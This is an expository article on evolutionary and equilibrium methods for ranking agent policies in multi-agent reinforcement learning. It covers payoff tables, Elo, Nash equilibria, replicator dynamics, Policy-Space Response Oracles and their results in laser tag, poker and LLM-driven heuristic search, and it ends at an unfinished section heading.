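# Evolutionary and Equilibrium Ranking of Agent Populations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

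## How matches between agents become a game that can be analysed

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent ends up with a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions. Researchers use evolutionary and equilibrium ranking methods to judge which policies are good when the main evidence is how the policies perform against one another. These methods treat each policy as a single move in a small game, fill in the game's payoffs from match results, and rank the policies by how they perform under rational play or simulated natural selection.

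A program that labels photographs can be scored by the share of a fixed set of pictures it labels correctly, but a poker program has no such score, because its winnings depend on who else is at the table. In games generally, a player's strategy can't be assessed apart from the strategies of the others, as *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) points out. Human experts can test agents only until the agents have trained far beyond human level by playing themselves. After that, only other agents can really test them, as Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) observed in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Language models are now tested this way too. On Game Arena, a public platform that Google DeepMind runs with the data-science site Kaggle, models have played one another at chess, and Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking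 with Game Arena*, announced the addition of poker and the party game Werewolf. Each model there plays every other many times, according to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*.

### The payoff table

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, play a two-player game without draws, and every pair plays many times. The invented results below show the share of games that the agent in each row won.

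| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 90% | 63.3% |
| B | 30% | – | 60% | 60% | 50.0% |
| C | 70% | 40% | – | 70% | 60.0% |
| D | 10% | 40% | 30% | – | 26.7% |

The matches become a game when two players each pick one of the four agents to play for them. A player's payoff is the chance that their agent wins minus the chance that it loses. If one player picks A and the other picks B, the first player's payoff is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the second's is −0.4. If both pick the same agent, each has a payoff of 0. A pair of choices, one by each player, is called a strategy profile and corresponds to one cell of the table.

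In their survey *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) call such a construction an empirical game, meaning a game model over a restricted set of strategies, with payoffs that come from simulation. The payoffs are estimates, and the four agents are a tiny part of all the ways one could play. An empirical game is also called a meta-game. The example in *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-game whose strategies are versions of the Go program AlphaGo and whose payoffs are their win rates against each other.

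The table is a zero-sum game, since one side's gain is always the other's loss. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so two traders can both profit from a deal, and two drivers at a junction can both end up worse off.

### Averages, Elo ratings and cycles

The simplest ranking orders agents by average win rate, which puts A first. Without D, however, the averages are 55% for C, 50% for A and 45% for B. A ranks first in the full table because it beats D, the weakest agent, so often.

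Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, are the usual refinement. They are also in wide use for language models, including on the Chatbot Arena site, as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes. Each agent i has a rating rᵢ, and the predicted chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between two ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After each game the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

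new rᵢ = old rᵢ + K × (S − P)

Here S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a step size, typically 16 or 32. Over many games the ratings settle where each agent's predicted total of wins matches its actual total. For the table above, these ratings are about +75 for A, +56 for C, +1 for B and −133 for D when shifted to sum to zero. If A then loses a game to C, which it had a predicted 53% chance of winning, its rating drops by 16 × 0.53, or about 8 points, with K = 16, and C's rises by the same amount.

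But 53% is a poor forecast, because A wins only 30% of its games against C. Elo also picks the wrong favourite between B and C. Such errors are not inevitable in practice. In a tournament of negotiating AI agents, *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) found that Elo ratings picked the winner 90% of the time, although it tested them on the same games that had produced them. The ratings also depended slightly on the order in which games finished.

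In the invented table, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Results are transitive when the agents fall into a single order of strength, and cyclic, or intransitive, when they run in a circle like this one. Balduzzi and colleagues showed how to split any table of this kind exactly into a transitive part and a cyclic part. The method first averages each agent's payoffs, counting zero for a match against itself, which gives 0.2 for A, 0.15 for C, 0 for B and −0.35 for D. The transitive part of each cell is the difference between the two agents' averages, so for A against C it is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. A's actual payoff against C is −0.4, so the cyclic part is −0.45. The cyclic parts in each row add up to zero, so they don't affect any agent's average.

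*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as games with cyclic behaviour, but finds that a transitive order still seems to hold for many players. The survey by Wellman and colleagues describes a 2020 study of popular two-player games that found a structure shaped like a spinning top, with cycles becoming rarer as play approaches the best possible.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

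A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the opponent's strategy. The best response to A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the strategies may be random. At equilibrium in the invented game, both players send A with probability 20%, B with 40% and C with 40%, and never send D.

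Against that mixture, A wins 0.4 × 0.4 from B and loses 0.4 × 0.4 to C, for a total of zero. B loses 0.4 × 0.2 to A and wins 0.2 × 0.4 from C, so its total is zero, and C's is too. D loses 0.4 on average. A player therefore can't gain by switching to any single agent. A leads by average and by Elo but gets the smallest share of the three agents in use, because its large wins over D don't help it against an opponent with no reason to choose D.

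Exploitability, or NashConv, measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. In the notation of Lanctot and colleagues it is

NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [ max uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

where σ is the current profile, uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, σ₋ᵢ is what the others do, and the maximum runs over everything player i could do instead. If both players always send A, each could gain 0.4 by switching to C, and NashConv is 0.8. If both pick among the four agents at random, each could gain 0.2 by switching to A, and it is 0.4. At the equilibrium it is zero.

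Zero here means only that none of the four agents does better; a fifth agent that nobody has trained yet might. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) tested for this possibility in a simulated market by training new agents against equilibria from an earlier empirical game. The new agents beat the equilibrium when they could also choose whether to buy or sell, but the study concluded that the equilibria were otherwise close to stable.

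### Why some equilibria are easy to find

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can look for the mixture of agents with the best worst-case result. This mixture earns an average of at least v against every opposing agent, for the largest possible v. The constraints are linear, so finding it is a linear program, which can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. The minimax theorem guarantees that the opponent's mirror-image problem gives the same v. Research on faster methods continues. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) gives one that reaches accuracy ε after roughly ε^(−8/9) multiplications by the payoff table, ignoring logarithmic factors.

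The value v is unique, but the mixture may not be. If a second copy of A is added to the table, any division of A's 20% between the two copies is an equilibrium. Which equilibrium is found depends on the algorithm. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) tested two standard algorithms on 180 random zero-sum games. R-NaD, the method behind the game-playing program DeepNash, found the most evenly spread equilibrium in every game that allowed a comparison, whereas CFR+, a method common in poker research, found a less even one in 94% of them. In a smaller set of test games, the choice of equilibrium changed the payoff against flawed opponents by less than 0.02. The choice could matter much more for a ranking based directly on the mixture's weights.

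The shortcut doesn't work in general-sum games, because the opponent is no longer trying to minimise the other player's payoff, so the worst case is a poor guide to what it will do. These games can also have equilibria that differ in value. In a textbook example, two friends choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. They get 3 and 2 if both go to Bach, 2 and 3 if both go to Stravinsky, and nothing if they go to different concerts. Going together to either concert is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each picks the concert they prefer with probability 3/5, and both average only 1.2. The strategy "go to Bach" is ideal in the Bach equilibrium but earns nothing in the Stravinsky one, so anyone who ranks strategies by equilibrium must first choose the equilibrium.

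Finding even one Nash equilibrium is hard. The problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts that computing an exact equilibrium with three players is complete for FIXP, a class of problems about exact fixed points.

Approximation helps somewhat. With two players and payoffs between 0 and 1, a simple method ensures that neither player could gain more than 0.5 by switching strategy. It starts with any strategy for the first player, finds the second player's best response to it, and then finds the first player's best response to that. The first player tosses a coin to choose between its two strategies while the second keeps its one, so each is best-responding at least half the time. The best guarantee from a polynomial-time method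 is about 0.3095, from Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*. With more players, the problem gets harder. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that for any guarantee better than the trivial one of 1, there is a number of players at which no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can achieve it. They assume PPAD-ETH, the hypothesis that a standard problem in PPAD takes roughly exponential time to solve. They note that the 2026 preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic on the related Exponential Time Hypothesis do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH.

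These results describe the worst case, and empirical games are often small and well behaved. Still, the results explain why researchers who rank agents in games with several players have looked for alternatives to Nash equilibrium.

### Letting the population evolve

Evolutionary game theory offers an alternative. Picture a large population in which every individual plays one of the four agents, meets random opponents, and reproduces according to its success. The replicator dynamics describe how the shares change:

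dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × [fᵢ(x) − f̄(x)]

Here xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ(x) is its expected payoff against the current population, and f̄(x) is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average. A computer runs the equation in steps, multiplying each share by 1 plus the step size times the bracketed term. With equal shares at the start and a step size of 1, the invented table gives the following rounded results.

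| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 33.5% | 24.3% | 32.6% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 23.1% | 36.7% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 34.5% | 21.8% | 40.9% | 2.8% |

In the first step A earns 0.2 against the mixed population while the average is zero, so its share rises by a fifth. A keeps growing while there are plenty of Ds to beat. As D dies out, C overtakes A, and by the fourth step A is shrinking. B recovers once C is more than twice as common as A, and the three shares then keep circling the 20/40/40 equilibrium without settling on it. When players have different roles, each role has its own population and the equations are coupled.

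Wellman and colleagues report that the replicator dynamics usually find equilibria in the empirical games that arise in practice, but they advise keeping another solver in reserve. Omidshafiei and colleagues argued more radically that, because evolving populations may circle without reaching a Nash equilibrium, a ranking might do better to describe where those populations spend their time. A later section describes their method, α-Rank.

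### From simulated auctions to deep reinforcement learning

The earliest explicit case in the survey by Wellman and colleagues is William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, on a game in which firms bid to form a supply chain. The game was too complicated to solve on paper, so Walsh simulated combinations of bidding strategies, estimated the payoffs, and looked for approximate equilibria among them. He and a group at IBM then studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, and in 2002 they made a general case for the approach, using both equilibria and evolutionary dynamics.

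One line of work continued at the University of Michigan. Much of it drew on the Trading Agent Competition, an annual series of market games in which research groups entered trading programs. The teams had quite different ideas, and analysts needed an empirical game to explain, for example, why the 2003 supply-chain contest was prone to bouts of ruinous price cutting. One simulated run of the supply-chain game took seven hours of processor time, and results varied widely with random customer demand, so the analysts corrected for demand statistically, which cut the simulation they needed by up to half.

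The other line of research started from the mathematical finding that some standard reinforcement learning algorithms behave much like the replicator dynamics. Researchers at Maastricht University applied evolutionary analysis to poker and auction strategies. Karl Tuyls and colleagues later applied it at DeepMind to the programs that had mastered Go, Capture the Flag and StarCraft.

In all the early studies, people wrote the strategies by hand. Researchers generated new strategies for auctions with genetic search in 2006, and with simple reinforcement learning from 2009. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues combined deep neural networks with empirical games in Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which brought many more researchers into the field. Researchers still use the older procedure, but with trained policies instead of handwritten ones. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary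 Dynamics* (2025) defines several styles of play, trains a policy for each, and fills the payoff table by simulation.

### Judging agents and choosing opponents

Before PSRO, researchers mainly used the payoff table to evaluate finished agents. PSRO also uses it to choose training opponents for the next agent. A rule turns the table into a probability distribution over the existing policies, and the new agent learns to beat opponents drawn from that distribution.

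The equilibrium ignores D, which is useful for evaluating agents, since beating D proves little, but may be a fault when training them. A new agent that practises only against the 20/40/40 mixture never meets D, and might lose to its odd style of play. Lanctot and colleagues expected this weakness from training against equilibria alone, so they kept every earlier policy in the mixture with some minimum probability. Wellman and colleagues cite a simple auction game in which even adding random strategies made the search considerably faster than always adding a best response to the equilibrium.

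They also warn against confusing the two jobs in experiments. A comparison of two rules for choosing opponents should assess both resulting populations with the same solver. Some earlier studies had instead assessed each population with the rule that chose its opponents.

### Noise, clones and growth

Both uses depend on the table, which can be misleading in several ways. The first is noise. Suppose the laboratory had played only 20 games per pair. B, which truly wins 60% of its games against C, would then lose the majority of them about one time in eight. If B lost 9 to 11, C would appear to beat every other agent, and the equilibrium would change from 20/40/40 to C alone. The averages of B and C would move by only five points each, but that would still lift C above A. Wellman and colleagues call an equilibrium that exists only in the estimated game "spurious". In 100 random auction games,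 they found many spurious equilibria at 100 samples per profile, and steadily fewer as the number of samples rose to 1,000. The section on noisy results discusses how many matches are enough.

Clones are copies, or near-copies, of agents already in the population. Training produces them all the time, for instance when successive versions of one agent are saved. If an exact copy of A is added to the table, A's average falls to 60%, because A scores only 50% against its copy. C beats both, so its average rises to 62.5% and it takes first place, although neither A nor C has changed. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) therefore lists the plain average as not clone-invariant. The equilibrium is more robust, since A and its copy share the old 20% and every agent's payoff against the mixture stays the same. But A's own weight can now be anything from zero to 20%, and if the copies differ slightly by chance,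 the solver may assign the whole share to the one with the luckier matches.

The payoff table grows with the number of agents and players. In two-player games, four agents make 6 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, which is manageable. In a five-player game, ten agents make 100,000 profiles, or 2,002 if the players are interchangeable. A larger table is not always a better guide to the full game. Wellman and colleagues reproduce a game with four strategies in which an analyst adds one strategy at a time and solves the game again each time. After the first strategy, a player could gain 3 by switching from the smaller game's equilibrium to some strategy in the full game. That gain rises to 4 after the second strategy and 5 after the third, and drops to zero only after the fourth.

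## Policy-Space Response Oracles in laser tag and poker

PSRO is a training procedure that builds its own payoff table. Lanctot and colleagues introduced it to address a weakness of independent reinforcement learning, the simplest way to train several agents at once. In independent reinforcement learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. Agents trained this way overfit to the partners they trained with and may do badly with others.

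### The training loop

The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Play the existing policies against one another and fill in the missing cells of the payoff table.
2. Apply a rule, the meta-strategy solver, that turns the table into a meta-strategy for each player: a probability distribution over that player's policies.
3. For each player, train a new policy against opponents drawn afresh in every episode from the other players' meta-strategies. The training procedure is called the oracle.
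4. Add the new policies to the population and go back to step 1.

In the 2017 version, the first policy moves at random. The opponents' policies stay frozen during step 3, so the learner faces a stable environment and can use any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm. Independent learners don't have a stable environment, because the other agents' policies change as they learn.

Rock-Paper-Scissors is small enough to trace by hand. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and both players start with a policy that always plays Rock. Suppose also that the solver finds a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table and the oracle finds an exact best response. The two players' populations then stay identical.

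| Round | Population | Meta-strategy | Best response | NashConv in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 2 |
| 2 | Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors | 2 |
| 3 | Rock, Paper, Scissors | one third each | nothing earns more than 0 | 0 |

In round 2 the table contains only Rock and Paper. Paper beats Rock, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on Paper, and Scissors is the best reply. In round 3 the table contains all three moves and the loop stops. NashConv stays at 2 until the end, so it does not reflect the progress made in the first two rounds.

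### Older methods as special cases

Several older methods turn out to be the same loop with a different rule in step 2.

| Method | Opponent that the new policy trains against | Result when play starts from Rock |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | The opponent's policy that is in training at the same time | Two learners chase each other |
| Iterated best response | The opponent's latest finished policy | Rock, Paper, Scissors, Rock and so on for ever |
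| Fictitious play | All earlier policies, with equal weight | Frequencies drift towards one third each |
| Double oracle | A Nash equilibrium of the current table | Stops after adding Paper and Scissors |

Fictitious play differs in round 2. Against an even mix of Rock and Paper, Paper earns 0.5, Scissors 0 and Rock −0.5, so the oracle returns a second copy of Paper. After five additions, with one tie broken in favour of Scissors, the population holds one Rock, two Papers and three Scissors, and each player could still gain 1/6 by switching to a best response. Because fictitious play weights every policy in the population equally, it can make a strategy more common only by adding another copy of it. Removing duplicates would therefore change the mixture that the next policy trains against.

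George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a way to compute equilibria. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average payoffs converge to the value of the game, and Lloyd Shapley found a general-sum variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors in 1964 in which the process never reaches an equilibrium. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that in the zero-sum case the error shrinks like t^(−1/2) after t rounds, so 100 times as many rounds would cut it to a tenth. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) refuted this with a 10-by-10 game in which the error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), so the same improvement takes at least 1,000 times as many rounds. An earlier counterexample relied on breaking ties in the most harmful way, but the new one has no ties after the first step.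 *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) has since shown that the polynomial rate can be arbitrarily slow.

### What double oracle guarantees

Double oracle comes from robotics. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), McMahan, Gordon and Blum studied a robot that plans a path while an adversary places sensors. There are too many possible paths and sensor layouts to list in a table, but the best path against a given mixture of layouts is easy to compute. Double oracle alternates between solving a small table and computing such best responses.

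In a finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle always ends at an exact equilibrium. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so eventually a round adds no new ones. At that point, each player's best response to the current mixture, out of all policies in the game, is already in the table. Since the mixture is an equilibrium of the table, no player can gain by switching to any other policy.

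The guarantee doesn't cover how many rounds this takes. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the only equilibrium uses every strategy, so the loop has to add them all. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) gives an example that is more troubling because its equilibrium is a single strategy. Two players each name a number from 0 to n − 1. The bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name n − 1. But if both start at 0, the best response is 1, the best response to 1 is 2, and the loop adds every number in order. Until it reaches n − 1, each player could still gain 2 points by switching to the next number.

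This is a problem because n can be large relative to the game. Zhang and Sandholm let the players spell out their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. Each added digit doubles the number of rungs, while the number of states grows only in proportion to the number of digits. With 20 digits, there are over a million rungs.

Such games seem to be rare in practice. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds usually give strong play, even in games with too many states to enumerate. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that in many games equilibria need few strategies, particularly when the games are long or reveal hidden information during play.

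*Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways in which PSRO loosens double oracle: any solver may replace the Nash equilibrium, any training method may replace the exact best response, and payoffs may be estimated by simulation instead of computed exactly. Each change weakens double oracle's convergence guarantee. If a reinforcement learning oracle finds no improvement, there may be none, or the oracle may have needed more training. The survey repeats the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for an outcome on which no improvement was found with the available computing power. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) assumes exact oracles when it states that PSRO with an equilibrium solver finishes in finitely many rounds.

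### Projected replicator dynamics

Lanctot and colleagues were unhappy with both fictitious play and double oracle. Fictitious play does not account for how good the earlier policies are, and double oracle does not train new policies against agents outside the equilibrium, such as D in the earlier example. In general-sum games, or with more than two players, its policies also overfit to whichever equilibrium the solver picks. Lanctot and colleagues wanted "general policies that should work well in any context", so they looked for a solver that favours strong policies but never drops a weak one completely.

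Their main proposal starts from the replicator dynamics, with a separate population for each player. A step of size δ changes the first player's shares from x to z:

zₖ = xₖ + δ × xₖ × [(Ay)ₖ − xᵀAy]

Here y is the second player's meta-strategy and A is the table of the first player's payoffs, so the bracket is again policy k's payoff minus the average. Because the average is the weighted sum of the individual payoffs, the changes cancel and the shares still add up to 1. But because the bracket is multiplied by xₖ, a policy whose share has fallen close to zero recovers very slowly, however useful it has become, and one at exactly zero never comes back.

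Projection prevents this. Suppose the population has K + 1 policies, the starting one and K trained ones. Whenever a share drops below γ/(K+1), the method replaces z with the nearest distribution, in ordinary Euclidean distance, in which every share is at least γ/(K+1). Minimising the squared distance under those constraints gives

new xₖ = max( γ/(K+1), zₖ − τ )

with the number τ set so that the shares add up to 1. In other words, policies below the floor rise to it, and the rest pay for this in equal amounts, unless that would take them below the floor too. The floors add up to γ, so the dynamics are free to distribute the remaining 1 − γ. Setting γ to 0 gives back the plain replicator dynamics, and setting it to 1 gives equal weights, as in fictitious play.

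For the four agents A, B, C and D from the previous section, γ = 0.4 sets the floor at 10%. In the replicator table, D's share fell to 9.7% at the second step. Projection raises it back to 10% by taking 0.1 percentage points from each of A, B and C. The same correction at later steps keeps D at 10% instead of letting it die out. This moves the balance point among the other three from 20/40/40 to 16% A, 32% B and 42% C. A new agent now meets D in one game out of ten. The mixture is also slightly exploitable. A, B and C each earn 0.04 against it, so NashConv is 0.08, compared with zero at the true equilibrium.

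The 2017 experiments also included two standard alternatives to the replicator method, with the same kind of floor on each policy's probability. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each policy would have done than the mixture, and weights policies in proportion to their positive totals. Hedge gives each policy a weight that grows exponentially with its accumulated payoff. In two-player poker, the replicator method had the lowest exploitability of the three, followed by regret matching.

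### Deep Cognitive Hierarchies

PSRO is slow because its rounds run one after another, and each new policy may have to learn the basics of the game from scratch. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version, Deep Cognitive Hierarchies (DCH), named after an economic model in which people reason to different depths about what others will do.

The experimenter fixes the number of levels, K, in advance. For n players, nK processes start at the same time, each training one policy for one player at one level. The bottom level plays at random. For example, the level-3 process for player 1 trains against a mixture of player 2's policies up to level 3. Every process regularly saves its policy and meta-strategy to a shared disk and loads the others' latest saved versions. These copies are always slightly out of date, so the result only approximates PSRO.

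DCH also does without the payoff table. Each process plays sample games between policies, keeps running averages of how its own policies do, and updates its meta-strategy from those averages. A full table for K policies per player has Kⁿ cells. In DCH, each of the nK processes stores up to nK policies and n short lists of weights, so the total grows as n²K². With five players and ten levels, that is 2,500 policies, compared with 100,000 cells in the table. These counts somewhat overstate the saving, because a cell is one number and a policy is a whole neural network. With two players there is no saving, since K² and 4K² grow at the same rate. All the main 2017 experiments except some of the poker had two players, and in those DCH's advantage was speed.

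### Laser tag with unfamiliar partners

To measure how far agents become fitted to their training partners, Lanctot and colleagues ran the same two-player experiment several times, changing only the random seed. Each run produced a policy for player 1 and a policy for player 2. They then paired every player 1 with every player 2 for 100 episodes and added up both players' rewards. If D̄ is the average total for pairs that trained together and Ō is the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

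R = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

They called this effect joint-policy correlation. The main test was laser tag on a grid. Each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. It scores a point by hitting the other agent twice with a beam, which sends that agent back to a starting position. The other two games were gathering, in which agents collect apples, and pathfind, in which both agents score when both have reached their destinations.

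| Game and map | Independent: same run | Independent: different runs | Loss | DCH: same run | DCH: different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
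| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

Independent learners lost a third of their reward on the smallest map because they met an agent from another run of the same experiment. On the largest map, where each agent sees the smallest part of its surroundings, they lost over 70%. Losses with DCH were far smaller. The published figures for the small3 map don't quite agree, since the averages imply losses of 60.7% for independent learners and 13.1% for DCH, but the gap between the two methods is wide either way.

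In the last two rows, gathering and pathfind, DCH agents scored about 6% and 14% less than independent learners, even with partners from other runs. The paper reports no correlation problem for DCH to fix in these games, presumably because the agents don't need to coordinate. Practising against a broad mixture helps only where unfamiliar partners are a real difficulty, and elsewhere it can lower scores.

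On small4, adding levels reduced the loss from 24.6% with three to 15.6% with five, but only to 15.0% with ten. When the experimenters used the top-level policy alone instead of the mixture, the loss rose to 14.7% on small2 and 27% on small3, but fell slightly, to 11.8%, on small4.

### Leduc poker and the price of adapting

Leduc poker is played with six cards, a jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each player puts in one chip and gets a private card, and a shared card is revealed between the two rounds of betting. The game is small enough for a computer to calculate NashConv exactly. Lanctot and colleagues made learning harder than usual by letting agents attempt illegal moves and penalizing them for it, so the agents had to learn the rules as well.

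The competing method was neural fictitious self-play, which adapts fictitious play to deep learning. One network learns to respond to the opponents, while another learns to reproduce the agent's average behaviour so far. Early in training, exploitability fell faster for PSRO and DCH. Their curves then flattened, with DCH's flattening the most in the two-player game, and neural fictitious self-play ended less exploitable than either.

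This order reversed against fixed opponents, from which PSRO and DCH won more than neural fictitious self-play did. The fixed opponents were a random player and two versions of a near-equilibrium strategy, one of which always took its most probable action.

The paper attributes the first result to how PSRO randomizes. A PSRO player draws one policy before the hand begins and follows it throughout. Good poker requires bluffing at the right frequency in many separate situations, some deep in the betting. PSRO ran for at most 20 rounds, so its solver had about 20 weights to adjust all those frequencies at once. A network trained to copy average behaviour can set each one separately. Later research addressed the same problem. Bighashdel and colleagues describe extensive-form double oracle, a 2021 method that keeps the game's sequence of moves in the small game and so can mix at each decision.

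To explain the second result, the paper tentatively suggests that PSRO's oracles had trained against a variety of flawed opponents and could recognise and respond to such flaws during play. On this reading, neural fictitious self-play computes a safe equilibrium, whereas PSRO gives up some of that safety to exploit weak opponents. The explanation is plausible but untested. A Leduc hand has only a few bets, which leaves little time to spot an opponent's habits, so training against poor play may be enough to explain the result without any adaptation during play.

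For DCH, a floor of γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, while γ = 0.1 gave the best results against the fixed opponents. This fits the idea of a trade-off, but it is surprising that the higher floor brought the agents closer to equilibrium, since a high floor was slightly harmful in the four-agent example. That example assumed exact payoffs and a finished population, whereas the poker agents were still learning from each other.

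### The loop in 2026

Researchers still run PSRO in much the same form, but they vary its components. *UC-PSRO* (2026) trains opposing swarms of vehicles, starting from a handwritten policy on each side. It solves the payoff table by linear programming and stops after a fixed number of rounds. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) notes that such methods more commonly stop when the equilibrium payoff changes by less than a threshold between rounds. Meeting either stopping condition does not prove that the method has reached an equilibrium of the full game.

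Researchers still worry about training against equilibria alone. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses PSRO to make a learned rule for updating strategies more robust. Each round trains a small network to exploit the current rule, then trains the rule against a mixture of 30% copies of itself, 30% exploiters weighted by the payoff table's equilibrium, 25% naive learners and 15% fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

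Solvers have changed more. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) say that few implementations solve the table exactly, and argue that the weights are better seen as something the players keep adjusting while the population grows. An earlier method resets all weights to be equal whenever a policy is added, which discards what the players had learned. Theirs calculates how the new policy would have done against the opponent's average play so far and starts it with the weight it would have earned. If two existing policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one earns 3, the shares become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, which preserves the old 2-to-1 ratio.

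Researchers now use projected replicator dynamics as a baseline for new solvers. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the solver's code over many generations, keeping the versions that gave low exploitability. They then simplified the best version to a solver that subtracts the population's average from each policy's payoff and applies regret matching to the result. Both the evolved and the simplified solver ranked in the top three on all 18 games, ahead of projected replicator dynamics and α-Rank on most of them. All the games were small, with exact payoffs and best responses, so the results don't show how either solver performs with noisy payoff tables.

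Language models can also serve as the oracle. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write game-playing policies as programs, which a later section discusses. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea outside games, to the search for heuristics, which are quick rules that give good but imperfect answers to hard optimisation problems. One player's policies are programs that solve problems, and the other's are programs that generate them. The payoff is the percentage by which the solver's answer is worse than a reference answer. Solvers try to shrink this gap, and generators try to widen it.

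The loop, called ASRO, otherwise follows the familiar steps. In each round, it fills in the table of solvers against generators, computes an approximate equilibrium, and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to evolve a new solver and a new generator, each against the other side's mixture. After eight rounds, Ke and colleagues compared the solvers with those from Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), which uses the same program search but trains on a fixed source of problems. Some of the average gaps follow.

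| Test problems | EoH | ASRO |
|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, same type as EoH's training problems | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Bin packing, hard set, items in random order | 8.40% | 8.06% |
| Bin packing, hard set, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Shortest tour, 100 random cities | 0.27% | 0.05% |
| Shortest tour, over 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Delivery routes, benchmark family X | 25.71% | 13.65% |

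In bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go straight into bins of fixed capacity. The largest improvement came when the smallest items arrived first, an order in which EoH did no better than two textbook rules. One generator had learned to produce sequences that look easy at first but later leave awkward gaps in the bins. The solver written in response gave up some tight early fits to keep useful space free.

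In an ablation on the tour problem, Ke and colleagues discarded old programs, so that each side trained only against the other's latest one, which is iterated best response. This version beat EoH but fell short of ASRO, especially on larger and more structured maps. The ordering was the same when EoH trained on a richer fixed mixture of maps. ASRO also kept its lead when both methods had equal computing time. Keeping the old programs evidently helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much the equilibrium weights add over equal ones.

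The table in ASRO has an unusual source of error, because for many problems nobody knows the best answer. In the delivery problem, the reference is the best set of routes that another program found within a time limit. If that program does badly on some type of problem, the gap looks too small and the generator seems weaker than it is. For bin packing, the fallback reference is a lower bound on the number of bins. It may be impossible to pack the items into that few bins, in which case the generator seems stronger than it is. More simulation would not remove either error, since both come from the reference.

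## Nash averaging applied to Go programs and Atari agents

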